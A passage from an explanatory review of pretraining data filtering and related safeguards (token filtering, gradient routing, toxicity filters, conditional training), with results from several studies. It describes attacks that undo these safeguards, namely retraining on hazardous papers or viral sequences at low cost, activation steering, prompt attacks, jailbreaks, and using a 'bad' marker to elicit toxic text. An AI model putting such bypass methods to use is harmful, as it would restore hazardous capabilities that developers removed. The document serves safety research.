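| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the ordinary test in the first row, both filtered models score below the 46% they would get by always picking the longest option. With fill-in scoring, their results are within the range expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice questions left after the easiest were removed, they still score nine or ten points above chance. Some of that margin is probably real knowledge, but some may be guesswork, because one or two of the three test models could answer some of the remaining questions from the options alone.

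Chen and colleagues' measure, the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that filtering removes, allows a rough comparison between the two studies. On all the WMDP biology questions, the strong filter removed 46%, compared with 33% in Anthropic's experiment. On the fill-in test, the weak filter removed 84% and the strong filter removed 100%. The studies used different questions, models and filters, but their results on the ordinary test are closer than "near chance" and "2.9 points" suggest.

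A filtered model might also do badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 more documents of multiple-choice questions, which they had first screened with the word list. Both models gained about two points on the harder WMDP questions, and the gap between them hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the result.

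The models' general ability held up well even though the filters had removed more than 8% of their training documents. The strong filter lowered MMLU scores by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on a single test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. A biology filter has no obvious way of helping with that, and scores on the test also rose eight to ten points after the extra multiple-choice training, so the test seems sensitive to training details that have little to do with the filter.

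The researchers mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity. Before any retraining, the two methods performed about equally well, though circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score slightly more and filtering lowered the fill-in score slightly more.

Among attacks made through the prompt, sixteen worked examples were more effective against filtering, while strings of tokens found by automated search were more effective against circuit breaking. Directly altering the models' internal activity as they read a question raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but not their fill-in scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack exploited a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. That would fit the fill-in result, since an attack that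 uncovered stored facts should have raised both scores.

### Retraining the filtered models

Filtering and circuit breaking differed most when the researchers retrained the models on WMDP's 24,453 hazardous papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The longest comparable test they knew of had run for 3,000 steps.

The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models improved more slowly and were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage over earlier safeguards. However, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information causes the slower recovery.

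These papers are close to the best training material an attacker could have for this test, because the WMDP question writers drew on them. In the ICLR 2026 version of their study, O'Brien and colleagues compared the papers with text that the filter had removed. They took the 80,000 removed documents with the highest hazard scores and retrained on about 150 million tokens of each kind of text. The removed documents raised WMDP scores less than the papers did, especially on the fill-in test. The researchers expect that an attacker with all the removed text could close much of that gap.

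Retraining the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, for a similar number of steps, gives clearer evidence of whether they still had the knowledge. The filtered models' WMDP scores did not change, because they had much less knowledge to recover. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores, so circuit breaking had only stopped them from using knowledge they still had. Many companies retrain open-weight models on their own documents for ordinary purposes, and could undo a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

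These results seem to conflict with those of *DETER*, in which about 100,000 tokens were enough for a filtered model to catch up, but the two studies measured different things. *DETER* tested how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can get much better at this task by picking up the vocabulary and style. Answering WMDP questions requires particular facts, each of which the model must have seen somewhere. The studies also differed in subject and model size, as *DETER* studied medicine and used models of up to about a billion parameters.

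O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering makes a model resistant to retraining. They write in their post about the study that they do not expect it to withstand unlimited amounts of good data, but hope it will be enough against people who have little data. Three hundred million tokens is a small amount by the standards of model training, about one token for every 1,800 the models had already been trained on. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can pay for a hundred training steps can usually pay for several thousand.

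The researchers think data is the more likely obstacle. The WMDP papers were already hard to collect, and assembling a collection of truly dangerous material would presumably take rarer expertise. They also say nobody yet knows how the effort of assembling such a collection relates to how well a model learns from it. Their estimate of the protection therefore depends on the attacker's resources at least as much as on the model.

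### Passages in the prompt, and false facts

A model trained on filtered data can still use information from a passage it is given. On O'Brien and colleagues' open-book questions, the filtered models scored close to chance without the passage that contained the answer, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. The small remaining gap may be because the filtered models lack background knowledge that helps in understanding a technical abstract.

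This is a serious limit for assistants that search the web, because the filter protects only against what the model would have remembered. How serious it is depends on how much the assistant adds to the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model, so the model may offer little extra help. That argument is strongest when one passage contains the answer, as in their test, and weaker when a task requires finding, comparing and combining many technical papers, which capable assistants can speed up.

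Circuit breaking covers part of this gap. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when given a passage containing the answer, because the method disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining the two methods also worked better than either alone against worked examples in the prompt and against direct changes to the model's internal activity. But none of the defences withstood retraining followed by questions with a passage, because retraining removed the disruption and the passage supplied the missing facts. Circuit breaking therefore adds little to filtering against someone who holds the weights.

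Besides removing hazardous documents, the researchers tried teaching the model false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced the content with badly misplaced school biology and was close to nonsense. They mixed each version into the data for the last stage of a filtered model's training.

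Neither version gave a clear benefit. The false documents seemed to slow retraining slightly on the multiple-choice test, but they didn't help on the other tests and often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. Since false documents could not have taught the model correct biology, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they made it familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately gave the model no consistent set of false beliefs, because the errors in different papers were unrelated. Earlier work at Anthropic had succeeded in changing a model's beliefs with generated documents, so the problem may be how these documents were written rather than the general approach.

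### Can a filter separate dangerous biology from useful biology?

Critics of filtering argue that no filter can be precise enough to be worth using, because the knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous overlaps heavily with the knowledge behind vaccines, gene therapy and disease surveillance. If a filter removes only the most explicit documents, a capable model can still work out much of the rest. A broader filter might remove enough knowledge to make the model safe, but it would also make the model a poor assistant for biologists and chemists, and the lost benefits could outweigh the reduction in risk.

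Some of the evidence supports this. Anthropic's filter cut the model's small margin above chance by only a third at a threshold that did not measurably reduce its other abilities, and more aggressive settings made the model worse at chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues themselves call it an open question how precisely a developer can target harmful information. The *Deep Ignorance* word list, which lowered the WMDP scores much more, includes terms that vaccine researchers use. The problem may be worse in other fields. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

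O'Brien and colleagues reply that their crude filter did better than this argument predicts. It lowered fill-in scores to chance with only minor effects on general ability, which they measured with tests that included high-school and college biology. Removing almost a tenth of the documents did so little damage that they consider removing too little a more common danger than removing too much. They accept that their filters flag many harmless documents, but regard this as an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve. Developers can also recover some of the loss by replacing what they remove with harmless biology, as the weak filter did.

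Their results answer the objection for biology up to college level, but not for research biology. The researchers left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of their measures of harmless knowledge because they overlap so much with WMDP. That was reasonable, since a drop in those scores would have been hard to interpret, but virology is also where a filter is most likely to destroy useful knowledge. Neither MMLU nor WMDP measures whether a working virologist would still find the model helpful. That would require testing filtered models on research tasks, and the models in this study were too weak for such a test to be informative.

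A developer that keeps its weights private may not have to give every user the same system. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users have a version that can search a database of sensitive material, while other users get the same model without the database. This relies on the model's ability to use supplied passages, which is a weakness when anyone can download the model. A company could also continue training a separate copy on the removed text and offer it only to registered scientists. Neither arrangement works for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot choose who uses it.

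Filtering may also work less well on larger models. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and knew less than other open models of their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 72% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has only slightly more parameters but had far more training. Larger models can often learn a fact from fewer mentions, so a large model might learn from the 500 harmful documents that the classifier missed in the example above, even if a small one could not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an unresolved question. If they do, developers will have to set lower thresholds and wrongly remove more harmless documents, as at the bottom of the table.

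Removing whole documents makes these mistakes worse. A long article may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a document filter must either keep or drop the entire article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that models learn effectively from such short passages, so a document filter has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch them.

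## Experiments that removed single tokens or protein sequences

### Medical tokens in ordinary documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found that documents very often mix medical text with other text. An article about growing vegetables without soil, for example, may mention that the method keeps out *E. coli* and salmonella. By their classifier's count, only about 23% of the documents in their web corpus had no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document filter discarded 18% of the documents, although only half of the tokens in those were medical, and most of the documents it kept still contained medical tokens.

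A model can learn a capability from tokens scattered through its training data. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Its training documents were in English, with an occasional quoted sentence of French, yet researchers could get it to produce basic French.

The researchers chose medicine as the forget domain (the knowledge they wanted to remove) because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They counted clinical information, drugs, virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry or public health. Biology was the closest subject they wanted to keep.

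The experiments tested two ways of dropping a token. Suppose the text reads "Measles spreads through the air, so the school closed," and the classifier has marked the first five words as medical. In loss masking, the model receives the whole sentence, but the training program ignores the loss on the marked words, so the model isn't trained to predict them. It still uses them as context for predicting "the school closed", and may learn something about measles that way. In token removal, the program also replaces each marked word with a blank, which prevents the model from learning from those words as context but leaves gaps in the text.

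### How the labelling works

A token filter needs a label for every token in the corpus. Rathi and Radford got their first labels from a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability model that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active on one kind of text. They took a published one with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and proceeded as follows:

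1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After the researchers dropped features with poorly fitting descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above their average). Requiring two reduced the errors from features that were too broad or badly described.
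3. They also marked any token next to a marked one if at least one medical feature was active on it, and repeated this until nothing changed. This step catches the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".
4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of these labelled tokens, half of them medical, and ran it over the full corpus.

The last step avoids running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus, which would cost too much. The classifier draws on two small language models, one that reads left to right and one that reads right to left, because the context that clarifies a word can come before or after it. For example, words on either side of "virus" may show whether it is a medical or a computing term.

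The token classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents. The document classifier scored higher, at 0.941, but its task is easier and it worked less well as a filter.

### Effective compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, using more data for the larger models. They first compared the two kinds of filter on 521-million-parameter models, at thresholds that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both filters made the models equally worse at predicting medical papers, token filtering harmed their prediction of biology papers less.

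To see how the effect changes with size, they converted losses into amounts of computing. They measured a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

effective compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

If a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10, the slowdown is 100-fold. For predicting medical text, 99% of the filtered model's training compute was wasted.

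For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size, because filtered models improve more slowly at medical text than unfiltered models do as they grow.

The direction of this result is much more reliable than the exact figure of 7,000. Loss falls slowly as computing increases, so a modest difference in loss becomes a huge ratio of computing. If loss fell in proportion to computing raised to the power −0.05 (an illustrative value), a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 1.56 times as high, and a slowdown of 30 a loss about 1.19 times as high. The largest model also used only several hundred times as much computing as the smallest, so the 7,000 appears to come from extending the unfiltered trend below the smallest model. Nor does the figure measure how much computing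 an attack would need, because an attacker starts from a trained model that already has grammar, general knowledge and some biology.

Loss masking acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, which gives it an unfair advantage on this measure, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one in the style of the US licensing exam. In the subjects the models were meant to retain, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

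The models also answered commonly searched health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made correct answers 10 to 20 times rarer, depending on which of the paper's two figures you use. Many of the answers were fluent nonsense. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the loss-masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model correctly linked botulism to food but listed the wrong bacteria.

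In another experiment, with models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. Developers who filter only the last part of the data to save money may therefore lose much of the benefit.

### Relearning medicine

Rathi and Radford also retrained their models on medical papers and counted the tokens each model needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test.

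| Safeguard, at 1.8 billion parameters | Tokens needed to catch up, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 times |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 times |

Before retraining, the RMU model's loss on medical text was about three times as high as the token-removal model's, so it appeared to have the least medical knowledge of all the models. Most of that loss disappeared within a couple of retraining steps, so a high loss before retraining is poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

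Document filtering did only a little better than RMU, a much smaller advantage than the tenfold one O'Brien and colleagues reported for their document filter. The two studies used different subjects and measures, and compared filtering with different unlearning methods. The medical tokens left in most of the surviving documents may also have given Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model a head start.

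### Wrong labels

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels about 11% of the time. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and trained new models. The first few percentage points of added error made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered less.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. The experiments suggest that this works if the model is large enough, because a large model can learn the retain domain from the text that remains. But at any given size, lowering the threshold made the models worse in all respects.

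The researchers also tested crude labels whose errors were not random. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained token classifiers on the result. These classifiers filtered only slightly worse than ones trained on the autoencoder's labels. In another test, a strong token classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels did better than its teacher, but a strong document classifier trained the same way did worse than its teacher.

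This matters most for frontier models. Rathi and Radford used labelling models far more capable than the models they trained, but a company training the world's best model won't have a more capable one to label its data. They also warn that the trend with model size could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples the filter misses, and their largest model is tiny by current standards.

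### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that says social media causes botulism should probably refuse all medical questions. But it may be unable to learn to recognise them, because its training data contained almost nothing about medicine. To test this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everyday requests normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

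The model trained with token removal refused the new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

Their explanation is that the token-removal model has an easier task, because it can separate words it was trained on from words it wasn't without learning what makes a question medical. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as models grew. But they did substantially worse on token-filtered models at telling neurology papers from infectious-disease papers. That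 is what one would expect if the model represents all of medicine as a single unfamiliar subject. It also means that a developer couldn't easily train such a model to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering questions about neurology.

The document-filtered model's failure also loosely fits this account. Its training data still contained medical tokens scattered through ordinary documents, so medicine was neither familiar nor clearly unfamiliar to it. The failure is less certain than the success of token removal, because the document-filtered model rarely refused everyday requests when the researchers trained the models to output a single refusal marker instead of a sentence. The token-removal model kept its advantage with this change.

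If refusals do follow unfamiliarity, a token-filtered model might also decline harmless questions about any subject that was rare in its training data, and everyday requests would hardly reveal this fault. Still, the result addresses a common worry about filtering. At least for a whole subject like medicine, removing the knowledge doesn't prevent later training from teaching the model to refuse, so a developer can use both safeguards.

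### Removing viruses from protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as text models learn from words. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. These predictions help with designing vaccines and medicines, but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The models are small, and developers usually release the weights.

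Filtering has become the usual safeguard for open-weight biological models. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi). Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

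ESM3-open is substantially worse than an unfiltered version at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but little worse on other proteins. Other researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the genomes missing from its training data and improved some of its abilities, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, compared filtered and unfiltered models of another design, ESM-2. The team, which included researchers at the AI Security Institute, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the entries in the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

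One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by effect agreed with laboratory measurements, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest. Among filtered models, which were trained without viral proteins, the gain was only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both gains were about 0.23. Filtered models were also worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins and, from 150 million parameters up, at predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the damage to the forget domain grew with model size.

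The filter's effect varied so much between virus families that the average is a poor guide to its effect on influenza. In the largest model, about 78% of the damage to amino acid prediction was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the mutation test, the score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering could prevent the most ability there.

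Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences and recovered almost all of the lost ability. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral amino acids was the most expensive case. It took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a standard AI processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Recovering the mutation scores took less than half as much computing. The retrained models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the decline was at least ten times smaller than the gap they had closed on viral proteins.

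Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a text-model retraining run like those of O'Brien and colleagues would also cost less than $100. The important difference between proteins and text is the data. Most viral sequences are in public databases, whereas a would-be weapon maker retraining a text model would have to find and assemble the right papers. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding data out of their estimate for this reason, and suggest controlling access to the data as a further safeguard. In support of that idea, they found that removing only some viral families did damage mostly within those families, so the model had not been able to make up for the missing sequences by learning from related ones.

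Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap on viral mutations between it and the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so a clear gap remained between the two fine-tuned models. Still, this result is less reassuring than the one for text, where retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' WMDP scores. General skill in judging mutations evidently carries over to viruses, and filtering out viral sequences can't remove it.

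### Do larger models recover more easily?

The two studies disagree about how recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The larger models in the Maiwald study learned faster at each step of fine-tuning, but not by enough to make up for how much further behind the filter had left them.

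Part of the conflict may come from how each team counted the tokens needed for recovery. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, so their largest model read roughly 30 times as many tokens as their smallest. The number needed for recovery could therefore have risen tenfold and still have fallen as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model about 315 billion tokens, so the share could rise only if the number of recovery tokens also rose. The disagreement may also arise because the models are of different kinds and each protein result comes from a single training run.

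The absolute cost, which is what an attacker pays, rose in the protein study from less than 15 cents of computing for the two smallest models to between $47 and $79 for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though the trend would have to continue well beyond anything they tested.

### Training knowledge into parts that can be deleted

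*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that works better than filtering when the classifier misses harmful documents. The developer keeps the harmful text in the training data but controls which weights it changes. When the model is trained on a document labelled as harmful, the training program blocks some or all of the gradient to the main part of the network, so the document mostly changes a small reserved part. The developer deletes that part after training.

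The main reason to prefer gradient routing to filtering is that it can work with imperfect labels, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject tends to be stored there too, and is removed when the developer deletes that part. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal activity, and after training that position was also associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". They also tested small models trained on children's stories, with the aim of making them forget stories that mentioned forests and trees. Gradient routing beat filtering when only some of the stories had labels.

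Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge of the forget domain leaks outside the reserved part of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the rest of the network. With a filter, all of the unlabelled text would have had its full effect. Larger models leaked less, though the paper tested only models with 8 million to 64 million parameters.

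They also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's topic labels. These labels miss some biology facts, which also appear in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given level of general ability, gradient routing left the model worse at biology than filtering out the biology articles did, even when the filter also removed articles on neighbouring subjects. Gradient routing needed 5% to 6% more computing for the same general ability.

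Retraining the models on biology mostly erased the advantage. The routed model and the broader filter's model each needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, while the narrower filter's model needed 85 million and a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. Gradient routing was therefore about as hard to undo as filtering, and both were far harder to undo than unlearning with RMU.

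Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They attached four small modules to a network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and trained each mainly on its own subject. A developer can then switch any combination of modules on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model from a single training run. Filtering would require a separate run for each version. A company could keep the virology module for approved laboratories, or delete it before releasing the weights publicly.

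Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of training that an ordinary model needed to predict the forget domain equally well. A score of 1 means that nothing was removed, and 0 would be ideal. With every document labelled, their modular method closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found the same trend, and these results extend it to models almost three times as large. With labels on only half the data, the modular method did much better than filtering in models with 800 million parameters, scoring 0.60 against 0.85, but this is still far from 0.

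Gradient routing also lacks the guarantee that comes with excluding a document. In the experiment with the four subjects, text on those subjects still updated the shared part of the network about half the time, because the modules work better that way. Shilov and colleagues blocked such updates for labelled text, but unlabelled text could still change any part of the network. Researchers therefore have to check whether the knowledge is gone after the deletion, using retraining tests like the ones above. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training into an assistant would erode the separation, and they expect that no method can cleanly separate subjects that overlap too much.

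## Experiments that removed toxic text and examples of bad conduct

Developers filtered insults and slurs out of pretraining data years before anyone tried to filter out virology. The earlier filters target a model's propensity to use toxic language. Many researchers measure toxicity with Perspective API, a scoring service for online comments. It estimates how likely people are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

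### Toxicity filters and minority groups

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents that scored above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. The researchers generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. The strictest filter cut this share from 44% to 17% for harmless prompts and from 87% to 41% for toxic ones.

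A simpler safeguard worked better, lowering the rates to 5% and 31% without removing any training documents. The researchers used the model trained on all of C4 to generate up to four candidates for each continuation, and a second classifier to pick an acceptable one.

Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. They also found that most of the high toxicity scores remaining after strong filtering were false alarms. Of the strictest model's continuations that Perspective API rated as probably toxic, 30% contained the word "gay".

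A classifier with this bias also distorts the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text, but the loss rose more on sentences about female actors than on sentences about male actors. Among ethnic groups, it rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in what Welbl and colleagues call white-aligned English. They did not count the removed documents by group. But Perspective API rated tweets in African American English as toxic more often, so the filter probably removed too much of that dialect, which already made up only 0.07% of C4.

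Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same bias without filtering any pretraining data. They tried four ways of making the finished GPT-2 less toxic, including fine-tuning on harmless comments and steering its output with a classifier. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method had an adjustable strength. At the strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English as on equivalent white-aligned tweets, compared with about three times as high for the original model.

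Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used in all four methods. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also attack minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of these groups as a sign of abuse. A pretraining filter built on the same labels would have the same fault.

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising toxicity. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on a model's internal activity and got an F1 score of 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a broader finding from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that toxicity filters made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas.

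### Filtering, weighting and labelling by reward

A filter uses a document's score only to decide whether to keep it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared filtering with other ways of using the score. They scored the pretraining text with the kind of reward function that developers use in post-training to score a model's own answers. They made the comparison for three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information such as names and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide.

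In the filtering version, the researchers dropped documents with a low average reward and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same. In the simplest weighting version, they kept all the documents and multiplied the loss on each sentence by exp(reward / β), so that the model learned more from sentences with high rewards. In the ideal case, this gives the same formula as reward training with a drift penalty, except that the training text takes the place of the reference model.

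The labelling version is called conditional training, and it has four steps:

1. The reward function scores every sentence, or every line of code.
2. A program puts a marker in front of each one, meaning "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't.
3. The model pretrains on all the text, markers included, with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. When someone uses the model, the software puts the "good" marker at the start, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

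Suppose 1,000 sentences in the training text begin "My neighbour is", and 200 of them continue with an insult. The classifier marks 190 of the insults "bad" and the other 810 sentences, including the 10 insults it missed, "good". An ordinary model learns to continue with an insult 20% of the time. The labelled model learns to do so about 1.2% of the time (10 in 810) after the "good" marker. Filtering out the 190 sentences would lead to the same rate, but only the labelled model learns from them what the insults look like, along with any grammar and facts they contain.

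Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Labelling lowered the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and it gave the best or joint-best balance between clean output and general ability on all three tasks. Filtering reduced unwanted text almost as much as labelling, and more for code style, but it lowered general ability more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. Weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly and still made the models less capable. The comparison somewhat favours labelling, because the labels applied to single sentences while the filter kept or dropped whole documents.

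The researchers also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, over ten rounds that built on the most successful attempts. Labelling and filtering generally protected best against these prompts, but every model's scores were still getting worse in the tenth round.

Labelling from the start worked better than correcting a model later. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 when labelling began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The team also tried reward training with a drift penalty but left it out because its results were not competitive, so the study provides little evidence about how early or late labelling compares with well-tuned reward training.

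Conditional training changes only the model's default behaviour. The model has learned to write toxic text after the "bad" marker, so anyone who controls the full prompt can use that marker to get it. A company that offers its model only through an interface can add the "good" marker itself, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

### When toxic text helps

If a model can learn from toxic text without imitating it by default, training on more of that text might be useful. Li and colleagues at Harvard tested this idea. They reasoned that a network that has seen little toxic text will store the concept of toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts. Suppressing toxicity later would then damage other abilities. In a toy network with too little room to store every pattern separately, a pattern overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew.

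They then trained models of about a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 the same and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. After pretraining, they tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from the ToxiGen collection.

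| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The forum text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction left it less toxic than the model trained on clean text. The difference was small for example answers and large for DPO and steering. After weak steering, both models were about equally good at predicting ordinary text, so the forum-trained model's lower toxicity did not come from a loss of general ability. Strong steering lowered its toxicity to 2.6 but greatly reduced its general ability. With more than 10% forum text, the steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the clean one.

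Models trained on more 4chan text also got better at identifying toxic statements in ToxiGen, which come from a different source, so they had learned to recognise more than 4chan's style.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Without steering, automated attacks succeeded on 80% of prompts against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with forum text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. With only 200 prompts, that 7.5-point gap could easily be chance.

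Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied a different propensity, willingness to comply with harmful requests. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections and rewrites of it. They then fine-tuned each model in the same way, first to refuse harmful requests and then on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on mathematics often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though the material is unrelated to safety.

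After these steps, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model pretrained only on the safest text, with a score of 0, complied with 43.8%. The researchers then added material to the safe text in stages. Rewritten versions of moderately harmful text, with context and warnings, lowered compliance to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the most harmful text lowered it to 25.1%, and essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

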